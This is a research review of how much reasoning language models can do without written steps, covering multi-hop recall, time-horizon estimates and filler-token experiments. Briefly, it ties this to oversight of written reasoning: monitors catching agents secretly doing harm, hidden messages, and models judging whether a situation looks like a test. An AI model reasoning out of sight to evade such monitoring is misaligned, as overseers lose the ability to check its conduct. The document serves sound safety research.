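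The network needs so much training data mainly because there are so many possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 20 × 20 = 400 two-hop chains from each person and 160,000 four-hop chains. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, the network learned four hops from the same amount of data as two. Training on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Mixing all the lengths from the start helped much less.

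Inside the four-hop network, the bridges appeared in order. Patching showed that the first one mattered mostly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and the later ones higher up. Yao and colleagues also proved that, for some sets of relations, a transformer needs more layers as the chain gets longer. If L is the number of layers, k the number of hops, p the bits per number, d the length of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer, then

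L ≥ k / (8 × p × d × H)

The proof assumes that the network's attention pattern doesn't depend on the person in the question. The bound is very loose. For the smallest GPT-2, with d = 768, H = 12 and 16-bit numbers, it requires a second layer only for more than a million hops. The patching, not this bound, is the evidence that each hop takes up layers in practice.

Large models don't train on millions of specially constructed four-hop questions, and it isn't clear how much of their ordinary text teaches the same skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence from models trained from scratch on general web text. Its task was easier in one respect, because the prompt contained the facts. Every model could report a birth year that the prompt stated directly. When finding the year took two hops, only the models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about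 50%, and they lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt included 500 tokens of other text. Small experiments can easily miss an ability that appears only with this much scale and training, so the failures of GPT-2-sized networks are better evidence about what makes two hops hard than about what a much larger model can do.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a model works through a chain hop by hop, each bridge should appear in an earlier layer than the facts that depend on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found exceptions. They used real-world questions with up to four hops and read the hidden states in the same way as Biran and colleagues. The table shows the average layer at which each item first became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions that it answered correctly:

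| Hops | First bridge, at the opening name | Final answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

With two hops, the bridge becomes readable before the answer, as expected, but with four, the answer becomes readable before the first bridge. GPT-J-6B, the other model tested, showed no such reversal between these two positions, although at the last word the four-hop answer again became readable before the bridges.

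Liu and colleagues conclude that the wording of a question activates likely answers in the early layers and later layers select among them, so models don't recall facts strictly in sequence. To test whether the early signal affects the result, they disturbed hidden states at different positions. In GPT-J, early layers at the last few words mattered more than those at the opening name, especially in longer chains. In Llama 3 8B, early layers at the last few words mattered much less. So Llama, the stronger model, seems to have relied mainly on the route through the opening name, even when the answer was already readable in early layers at the end of the question.

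The early answers may well be shortcuts. Llama 3 8B, a small model released in 2024, got 275 of these four-hop questions right and failed 397 others for which it could recall every fact, a success rate of 41%. Even Gemini 3 Pro scored at or near chance on Greenblatt's four-hop questions, which he designed to be hard to guess. The bridges appeared in the expected order in Yao and colleagues' network, which had only invented facts and no familiar associations to use as shortcuts.

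## December 2025 to June 2026: measuring the longest problems solved without written steps

Scores on four-hop questions and five-digit products have no common unit, so neither shows in general how much a model can work out before it answers. From December 2025, researchers put such problems on a single scale, the time a person needs to solve them. They wanted this measure mainly because it matters for oversight that relies on written reasoning.

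In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) used the design of Google's Gemma 3 models to calculate upper limits on the longest computation the models can do without readable intermediate steps. Tests on actual problems give a lower limit, because a model may be capable of more than a test shows.

### The 50% time horizon

The method comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks and had models attempt the same tasks. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time people take:

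P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ln t − ln h)))

Here t is the human time and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers choose a and h to make the curve fit the model's successes and failures as closely as possible. Longer tasks are usually harder, so a is negative. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The odds of success, P / (1 − P), equal (t/h)ᵃ, so every doubling of the human time changes the odds by the same factor. On METR's software tasks, a doubling typically multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). That corresponds to a = −0.87. With this slope, a model with a horizon of 3 minutes would do as follows:

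| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 77% |
| 1.5 minutes | 65% |
| 3 minutes | 50% |
| 6 minutes | 35% |
| 12 minutes | 23% |
| 1 hour | 7% |

The model would reach 80% only on problems that take people about 37 seconds. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and the model may need only a moment. A model has an even chance of success on average across tasks as long as its horizon, but its chance varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon with written reasoning was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results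 on the rest.

Human time is also a poor guide to serial depth, the number of steps that must be done one after another. A long column of numbers takes a person a while to add up, but its serial depth is low because different parts can be added at the same time. For this reason, METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them at the same time. The same objection applies to a single problem that takes a person long only because it has many independent parts. A horizon of 3 minutes is therefore no evidence that a model can do 3 minutes' worth of steps that each depend on the last.

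The method also assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for the model. METR leaves out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the human time raises the odds of failure by less than 28%. METR found that the relationship weakened on one set of science questions as models came close to solving them all, and it could no longer measure those models' horizons reliably.

### Competition mathematics

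In December 2025, Greenblatt applied the method to no-CoT answers, using the 907 competition problems on which Opus 4.5 had scored 45%. About 600 of the problems come from MATHCOUNTS (a US middle-school competition), about 250 from Hungarian high-school competitions, and about 40 from a recent HMMT (a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students). They are easy for competition problems. Most need little more than basic algebra, and many involve a fair amount of arithmetic.

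Greenblatt used Opus 4.5, with reasoning turned on, to estimate how long each problem would take the median qualifier for the AIME, a three-hour exam for strong US high-school students. He did not time anyone. By these estimates, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 3.5 minutes without written steps. The raw results agree with the fitted curve. When the prompt stated the problem five times, which helps somewhat, the model solved about half of the problems it had rated at 3 to 4 minutes.

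One weakness is that the same model estimated the times and solved the problems. If it tends to give low estimates for problems that suit it, the estimates will predict its success better than real human times would. Estimates below half a minute also probably don't mean much, and the set has few problems that short, so Greenblatt could not get meaningful horizons for weaker models such as GPT-3.5.

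Mistakes in the answer key are a smaller concern. Opus 4.5 had extracted the problems from PDF files with little checking, and Greenblatt thought that more than 2% of the answers might be wrong. But with written reasoning the model got 90.6% of all the problems right, and 97.6% of the easier ones, so errors in the answer key did not cause most of the failures without written steps.

In July 2025, METR estimated that the best models, when writing out their reasoning, could solve contest mathematics problems that take people 50 to 200 minutes or more. That is at least 14 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, a newer model, without written reasoning. The comparison is rough because METR's human times were also estimates. For its AIME problems, a former contestant divided the exam's 180 minutes among the 15 questions, assuming that the longest takes five times as long as the shortest, and then adjusted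 for how often people fail.

### Fourteen models on 43 benchmarks

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises a study much broader than competition mathematics. They published the study, known as Think Fast, in June 2026 with 18 co-authors, including Greenblatt. It covers 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (2026), and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, general knowledge, puzzles, the use of software tools, and tasks related to AI safety, such as spotting hidden messages. The main estimate uses the 32 benchmarks that need only short answers, which leave the models little room to write out steps.

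The study measures the difficulty of each question in two ways. The first is the average time a person needs to answer it with a calculator, paper and pencil. Some benchmarks came with human times, and the researchers ran small trials for others. For the rest, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the times after being given examples of real ones. A person with a calculator can multiply two five-digit numbers in a few seconds, so a model that can do it in one pass gets credit for only those few seconds.

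The second measure uses reasoning tokens instead of human times. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, attempted each question eight times with written reasoning, and the researchers counted the reasoning tokens in its shortest successful attempt. They dropped the questions it never solved, which removed some of the hardest ones, but the other models rarely solved those when answering without CoT.

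| | Human time | o3-mini reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's 50% horizon | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Doubling time | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for the doubling time | 167 to 691 days | 341 to 571 days |
| Forecast for 2028 | 7 minutes | 3,700 |
| Forecast for 2030 | 25 minutes | 12,000 |

The forecasts extend the fitted trend, and GPT-6 Astra passed the 7 minutes in September 2026.

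To get the intervals, Ward and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new random selection of benchmarks, questions and attempts from the original ones, and varied the human times to allow for errors in them. They did not allow for errors in the token counts, which is one reason the second interval looks so much narrower.

The figure of 3 minutes is very uncertain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up with the same tests, gives a 95% interval for GPT-5.5 of 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The trend may be more reliable than any single horizon. Kwa and colleagues explain in their own study that if the chosen tasks happen to be easy for models, all the horizons will be too long, but the rate of growth will be affected much less.

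GPT-5.5 probably saves far fewer than 1,500 forward passes by answering in one. The 1,500 tokens come from o3-mini, a much weaker model, and written reasoning usually contains restatements, checks and dead ends that the answer doesn't depend on. Steps that don't depend on each other also have to be written one after another, while a network can do them in parallel.

Ward and colleagues regard their horizons as lower limits, because answering immediately is unnatural for models trained to reason first, and better prompts might lengthen them. They suggest that 3 minutes' worth of unwritten reasoning could be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough to make complex long-term plans.

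An average over so many benchmarks hides large differences between kinds of problem. The follow-up lists GPT-5.5's scores without written steps, and these are some of them:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| School word problems (GSM1k) | 84% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% |
| Chains of look-ups | 63% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% |
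| Sudoku | 25% |
| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic clues) | 3% |
| Puzzle Baron logic puzzles | 3% |

The competition problems appear to be Greenblatt's. If so, GPT-5.5 scored slightly below the 45% that Opus 4.5 had scored on them months earlier, although the prompts may have differed. Guessing would score 25% on the science questions.

The word-problem results are a clear advance on 2024, when GPT-4 scored 44% without written steps on the older GSM8K. The puzzles in the last three rows, where one deduction often depends on another, remained the hardest.

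### Growth with and without written steps

Horizons have grown faster with written reasoning. Ward and colleagues compare their doubling time of 373 days with one of 182 days, which they attribute to Kwa and colleagues. A version of the Kwa paper gives 207 days, with an interval of 166 to 240. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated the estimate to 196 days overall and 131 days since 2023.

The horizons with and without written steps grew at similar rates up to GPT-4's release in 2023. Since then, the one with written steps has grown about twice as fast. Ward and colleagues say this is because most of the gains since GPT-4 have come from reasoning that models write out, rather than from more reasoning in each forward pass.

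The doubling times alone are weak evidence of a difference, since the interval from 167 to 691 days includes every estimate for written reasoning except the one for the years since 2023. The interval for the token measure excludes those estimates, but tokens and minutes needn't grow in proportion. The sizes of the horizons are better evidence. OpenAI's o3 reached about 110 minutes with written reasoning in the spring of 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached about 3 minutes without it a year later. The first figure comes from software tasks and the second from a mixture, but METR had found that horizons for software, science questions and contest mathematics were roughly similar, so the difference in tasks is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

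Written reasoning may not explain all of the faster growth. METR's tasks let a model run commands, look at the results and try again. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth to greater reliability and to improvements in recovering from mistakes, using tools and reasoning logically. A model that has to answer immediately can't benefit much from being able to recover from mistakes.

### Too few long tasks

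A reader of the online summary of Think Fast pointed out that, in the main analysis, only one type of task takes people more than half an hour. In that task, which comes from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, the model reads a record of what an AI agent did and judges whether the agent was secretly doing something harmful. When the record included the agent's written reasoning, GPT-5.5 caught 99% of the harmful cases at a low rate of false alarms. It caught 56% when it could see only the agent's actions.

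Another reader noticed that Claude Opus 4.7 did well on tasks of under a minute and on tasks of about an hour, but badly on five-minute tasks. The fitted curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so it can't describe this pattern.

The pattern fits even less well with the model in Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In that model, errors compound as in Dziri and colleagues' argument, so the chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. An hour is 20 times as long as a 3-minute horizon, so a language model with that horizon would solve an hour-long task about once in a million (2²⁰) attempts.

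The most likely explanation is that people take a long time to judge these records mainly because there is so much to read. A transformer processes the whole text in parallel, and noticing one suspicious action doesn't require a long chain of steps. METR similarly says that searching for a few items in a text of ten million words should not count as a long task.

Ward's co-authors replied that the full set of benchmarks contains more long tasks, which they had left out of the main estimate because the answers are longer. Including these tasks slightly shortens the doubling time, because the newest models can do some long software tasks by issuing one command after another without comment. They also pointed out that they vary the human times in their calculation, so a question rated at less than half an hour sometimes counts as longer.

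The first reply is inconclusive. The researchers prohibited comments and plans in the code for some of these tasks, but a model that issues a series of commands can still use each result to choose the next command. These tasks therefore provide little evidence about what a model can do in one forward pass.

Long tasks, however, have less influence on the estimated horizon than tasks the model has about an even chance of solving. In this kind of fit, a question's weight in locating the horizon is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly. This product is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.05 when P is 5% or 95%. For a model with a horizon of about 3 minutes, questions that take people a few minutes therefore matter most. Long tasks mainly affect how steeply the curve falls.

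The researchers also recalculated the trend with each benchmark left out in turn. SHADE-Arena and a test of whether a model can spot sabotage in AI-written code were among the few that had a strong influence, but leaving out any one of them did not materially change the doubling time or its uncertainty. The reader who had raised the problem replied that both versions of the SHADE-Arena task should be left out together, because they are so similar that one can stand in for the other.

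That would be a better test, but no such check can replace the missing tasks. The random selections behind the interval also include only benchmarks that the researchers had already chosen. METR (2026) examined its own estimates and concluded that the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choices made in the analysis. The rate of growth up to 3 minutes has reasonable support. The study has very few suitable questions in the range covered by the forecast of 25 minutes by 2030, so confirming that forecast would require new ones.

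### Human times that a model estimated

Claude estimated many of the human times in Think Fast, including those for some of the most influential benchmarks. Ward and colleagues also calculated the trend using only questions with measured times. The doubling time hardly changed, at 349 days, but the interval widened to between 166 and 1,883 days. The measured times therefore agree with the estimated ones but are not enough to establish the trend on their own.

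If Claude's time estimates were all twice the true value, every horizon would come out twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. If Claude overestimated the times only for long questions, newer models would seem to have improved faster than they had. The token measure doesn't depend on Claude's estimates, and its similar doubling time of 437 days is some evidence that such errors did not create the trend.

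Measured times have problems too, because they depend on who does the task. In one of Kwa and colleagues' tests, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software problems as the people who maintained the software. Greenblatt's 3.5 minutes is for strong high-school mathematicians, and the 3 minutes in Think Fast is for a more varied group, so the two figures are close partly by coincidence.

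*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how long tasks take humans without collecting new timings. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts difficulty into minutes using tasks with known human times. On METR's tasks, difficulty accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. But those models could write out steps, which makes a long sum easy. The same sum may be impossible for a model that has to answer at once, so the conversion would have to be worked out again for no-CoT answers.

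### Recall mistaken for reasoning

A person may need several minutes to work out the answer to a science question that a model has memorised. The question then adds minutes to the model's horizon, although the model did no reasoning. One reader imagined a set of 32 benchmarks, ten of which tested knowledge of baseball players' birthdays. A model that had memorised more birthdays would get a longer horizon, and the problem might not show up in the statistics.

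Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test recall, but argue that many others need reasoning, so the horizon tracks reasoning well but imperfectly. They also calculated the trend separately for different subjects and found doubling times of 246 to 387 days, so a few fact-heavy benchmarks are unlikely to have produced the overall growth.

This objection applies more to the horizon's level than to its growth. GPT-5.5 scored 64% on the science questions, where knowledge helps a great deal, and 3% on the two kinds of puzzle at the bottom of the table, where it helps very little. Those puzzles may have been too long, but a reader reported that GPT-5.5 also failed at a much easier task. Without written steps, it could not reliably count down while replacing multiples of 7 with a word, even with numbers below 100. Most adults could tell in a few seconds whether a number under 100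 is a multiple of 7.

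## April 2025 to July 2026: what written tokens add

A chain of thought helps a model in two ways. It records intermediate results for later steps, and each extra token gives the network another position at which to compute. Researchers can separate these effects by replacing the reasoning with meaningless text. If the score doesn't drop, the extra computation helped more than the content.

### Where written reasoning helps

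*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 110 papers from three conferences that compared chain of thought (CoT) with direct answers. On average, CoT raised scores by 14.2 points on tasks that a program could carry out, such as sorting words, by 12.3 points in mathematics and by 6.9 points in logic. On all other tasks together, models scored 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

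Their own tests of 14 models showed the same pattern. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

Sprague and colleagues also tested which part of the work benefits from writing. Models turned school word problems into short Python programs. The researchers then compared three ways of getting the answer: the model gave it immediately, the model traced through the program in writing, or a computer ran the program. For many models, tracing the program in writing helped much more than having the program alone, and running it usually worked best. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that models are better at setting up a calculation in one pass than at carrying it out.

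Those models had no special training in long reasoning. Many newer ones have, and some let the user turn reasoning off, which makes it easy to compare the same model with and without it. *SyntaxBench* (2026) made this comparison for operations on the letters of a string. With one example in the prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B scored higher with reasoning turned off. For Google's Gemma 4 31B, reasoning made no difference on four tasks that the model had nearly mastered. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises a broader benchmark in which reasoning generally helped with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games. It helped little with simple factual questions, and some scores fell.

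However, a model can still write out its reasoning when reasoning is turned off. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, still wrote replies of about 4,000 tokens to AIME competition problems. A judge model classified 92 to 100% of such replies from three Qwen3 models as containing reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) likewise describes the "off" setting as a softened form of thinking. Many comparisons of reasoning on and off therefore compare long written reasoning with shorter written reasoning.

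### Skipping the thinking phase

The best-known result of this kind comes from Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They used an open model with 32 billion weights that had learned to reason from the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese reasoning model. The smaller model normally writes a long search, with checks and false starts, and then a clean solution that ends in the answer. In their NoThinking method, the researchers replaced the search with one prewritten sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking," and the model went straight to its solution.

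NoThinking removes the search, but that solution still contains a written derivation, often hundreds of tokens long, so NoThinking is not a no-CoT test.

When Ma and colleagues set no limit on length and took one answer per problem, NoThinking did as well as full thinking on two sets of formal proofs, with less than a third of the tokens. On the other benchmarks it did worse. The gap closed when they drew many answers per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of them was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of answers. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

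pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model gets right only 10% of the time has a pass@16 of 81%.

The researchers also compared the two methods at equal token budgets. When a reply reached the limit, they made the model give its final answer immediately. On problems from AMC 2023, a US school competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% with 700 tokens and full thinking scored 28.9%. Such a tight limit favours NoThinking because a model that is still thinking at token 700 may not have started its solution. With about 3,500 tokens, full thinking did better when the model gave one answer per problem, but NoThinking did better when it gave two or more.

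A high pass@k is useful only if someone can tell which answer is right. A computer can check formal proofs, and on those NoThinking with parallel attempts matched full thinking in about a seventh of the time. Ordinary mathematics has no such check, so the researchers chose between answers by a vote weighted by the model's confidence. On AIME 2025, with 3,500 tokens per attempt, at least one NoThinking attempt was right for 54% of the problems, compared with 40% for full thinking. After the vote, NoThinking scored 33% and full thinking 30%, a difference of one problem in 30.

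Several short attempts can therefore replace some of the search in a long chain of thought. The experiment does not show how much of the short solution the model could also have skipped.

### Recalling a single fact

Reasoning helps models answer questions about a single fact, which is surprising because such questions have no steps to write out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and with Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which uses fixed templates. For each question, they sampled up to 100 answers with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

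About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions take a single hop. Those that take several hops or need reasoning did not gain more from written reasoning than the rest, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison. Some of the benefit of written reasoning on chains of facts may therefore come from better recall of each fact, not only from joining the facts together.

To test the effect of extra computation alone, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% with reasoning turned off to 26.2% with the repeated phrase on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

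Part of that rise could come from having reasoning on, if the model has had more training in that setting. The researchers therefore also tested a single copy of the sentence with reasoning on. The repeated version did consistently better, so the extra tokens did help. For example, the model was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It wrongly answered 2019 with reasoning off and was also wrong after a single "Let me think," but it correctly answered 2018 after the long repetition. On SimpleQA-Verified, pass@k improved up to about 2,000 tokens of repetition and then declined.

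The content of the reasoning also helped. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer. They then turned reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k and worked much better than meaningless text of similar length. They call the effect factual priming, by analogy with human memory, where thinking of one thing makes related things easier to recall.

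In one of their examples, the model had to name the tenth king of Nepal. It gave a wrong name with reasoning off, but with reasoning on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. With reasoning off, it also answered correctly when the prompt listed the other kings, but failed when meaningless text replaced that list.

In Google's article about *Thinking to recall*, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) compare listing the first nine kings to a warm-up. But anyone who doesn't know the tenth king by number would have to list the kings and count. The list is then a set of written steps, and the question requires more than recalling a single fact. Some of what the researchers count as priming may be ordinary step-by-step work.

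Facts that a model recalls in its reasoning can also be wrong, and its answers are then less often correct. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41% of answers were correct when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71% and 32%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions lead to more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

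### Counting to 300 and repeating the question

Language models released before 2024 gained nothing from filler tokens, such as "Let me think", unless they were specially trained to use them. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating the question did not help the models of that time either.

In December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that this had changed. He used the 907 competition problems from his time-horizon estimate and made every model answer immediately. In one version the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after the problem, and in another it stated the problem five times:

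| Model | Problem once | With a count to 300 | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.6% | 16.9% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0% | 29.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 44.0% | 42.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% |

The earliest model with a measurable gain from filler was Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, so the ability had existed for well over a year before anyone reported it. The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5's score, which was 50% with rows of dots and 51% with 300 words of lorem ipsum. Counting to 3,000 did no better than counting to 300.

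The gains were larger on the randomly generated arithmetic problems. Opus 4.5's score rose from 47% to 59% with a count to 100, and to 60% when the prompt stated the problem ten times. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 53% to 68% with the problem repeated but fell to 32% with the count, for unclear reasons.

A reader suggested that the gain might come from the wording of the prompt, which described the filler as extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt tested this by varying the wording, and the results showed that the filler tokens themselves caused the gain. Opus 4.5 scored 51.1% with the usual explanation, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% with the numbers described as distractors. With a prompt that mentioned filler but contained none, it scored 45.8%, almost the same as its baseline of 45.2%.

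Repeating a question can also help because each position in a transformer can read only earlier positions. If a prompt lists 50 names before the question "Which name is 25th?", the model processes the names without access to the question. In a repeated prompt, the second copy of the names comes after the first copy of the question, so the model can use the question when processing them.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) found that repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's score on this task from 21% to 97%. Across seven models and ten tests, repetition helped significantly in 47 of 70 combinations and hurt in none. Adding full stops to make the prompt equally long did not help. The researchers asked the models not to reason but did not force the first token to be the answer, so their test was less strict than Greenblatt's. The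 results still suggest that those models, from 2024 and early 2025, benefited from a second reading and could make little use of extra tokens that carried no information. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, repetition made little difference, probably because models often begin their reasoning by restating the question.

### How reliable the filler gains are

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models with filler in July 2026. Five of them show the range of results, here with a count to 100:

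| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Four-digit products, no filler | Four-digit products, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

The arithmetic problems had five to seven operations, like Greenblatt's, and the results for Opus 4.5 closely match his. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 gained only on multiplication, where they already did well. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% and 98.5% without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

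The largest gain in the study, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is probably an artefact. The testers could not write the opening of that model's replies, and about 90% of the replies contained written reasoning. They discarded those replies, which probably left the easier problems.

For Opus 4.5, filler helped only when it came after the question. This would be expected if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem, since positions before the question have no access to it. But Baherwani and colleagues found that filler helped Qwen3-235B with multiplication, when the prompt had no examples, even if they blocked the filler positions from accessing anything before them. The model scored 57.3% with no filler, 60.9% with filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. The blocked filler received no information about the problem, so it may have helped by changing the position of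 the answer or how the model divided its attention.

Filler can also disrupt a model. A list of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from 91% to zero because the model abandoned the short answer format and wrote very long replies. A change in score is therefore not enough to show that a model computes anything at the filler tokens, and researchers have to examine the model's internals to establish that.

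### Reading the computation at the filler tokens

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, did this with two very large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They chose tasks with clear intermediate values, such as:

- One fact: the age at which Mozart died plus 93 (35 + 93 = 128).
- Two facts: the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80).
- A chain of equations: if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

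Solved in order, the last example gives 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. The prompt contains every number that the model needs.

| Task | Model | No filler | Best filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Brauer and colleagues then translated the hidden states at the filler tokens into words, using the calculation that normally turns the last layer's output into a token. In the two-fact task, the first number was readable at the first few filler tokens, the second number at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

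The researchers then used patching to test whether the model uses these values. They took pairs of one-fact questions that add the same number to different facts, and copied the model's internal states at the filler tokens from one question into the other. The answer to the question they copied from typically rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of likely tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. The model therefore uses the values at the filler tokens, but it can also still use the question directly, and the copied states usually did not override that.

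The researchers also tried to find the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 50 most prominent words from the hidden states at the filler tokens, without the question or the answer. Its first two guesses contained the right value or values for 82 to 94% of problems, depending on the task and model. The test covered only problems that the model had solved, and the researchers chose tasks whose intermediate values could each be expressed as a single word or number, which is much easier to recover than a vague plan.

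### Why filler adds width and not depth

When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its reasoning for the chain of equations, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the position where the model wrote it. With dots instead of written steps, earlier values appeared in lower layers and later values in higher ones, as in a direct answer with no filler, but they were spread over many positions. Brauer and colleagues based this on a visual comparison for a single task, but the result is what one would expect from a transformer's design.

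If a model computes 2 × 51 = 102 at the tenth dot, in layer 20, later dots can read that result only from layer 21 upwards. If the model wrote "102", the result would go back in at the first layer, but a dot is the same input whatever the model computed before it. So a 60-layer model that needs four layers per step can do at most 15 steps in a row, however many dots the prompt contains.

Text that researchers fix in advance can't get a model past the depth limit of a single pass. This applies to the repeated sentence that Gekhman and colleagues introduce as a possible way past the limit, and also to repeating the question.

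Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved what filler tokens can add in theory. If the number of layers is fixed and the number of filler tokens grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in TC0, the class for threshold circuits of fixed depth. In the proof, each filler token checks a different combination of items. For example, to check whether any three numbers in a list of 20 add up to zero, 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 tokens could each test one combination at the same time.

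Tracking a long list of card shuffles is probably outside TC0, so filler tokens probably can't let a model with a fixed number of layers track lists of every length.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, showed that the result also holds for the softer kind of attention that real models use, and that the lists of numbers for each token don't have to get longer. However, if each number has a fixed number of bits, filler lets the model solve only problems in the smaller class AC0. Depth can grow only if the model runs its layers again. *Looped Transformers* (2026) similarly describes filler as enlarging the workspace and looping as adding sequential steps.

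This theory can be consistent with the result on the chain of equations, where filler doubled Kimi K2's score although each step depends on the last. Four operations fit easily into about 60 layers, so depth probably did not limit the models. They had enough layers for the steps but did them unreliably. Extra positions may let a model compute the same value in several places, or store separately values that would otherwise share the answer position. Greenblatt likewise notes that filler can help with very serial problems without removing the limit that the layers impose.

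### Which problems gain most from written steps

Results from Greenblatt and from Gekhman and colleagues allow a rough comparison between meaningless text and real reasoning:

| Task and model | No extra text | Meaningless text | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% |
| SimpleQA-Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
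| EntityQuestions, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

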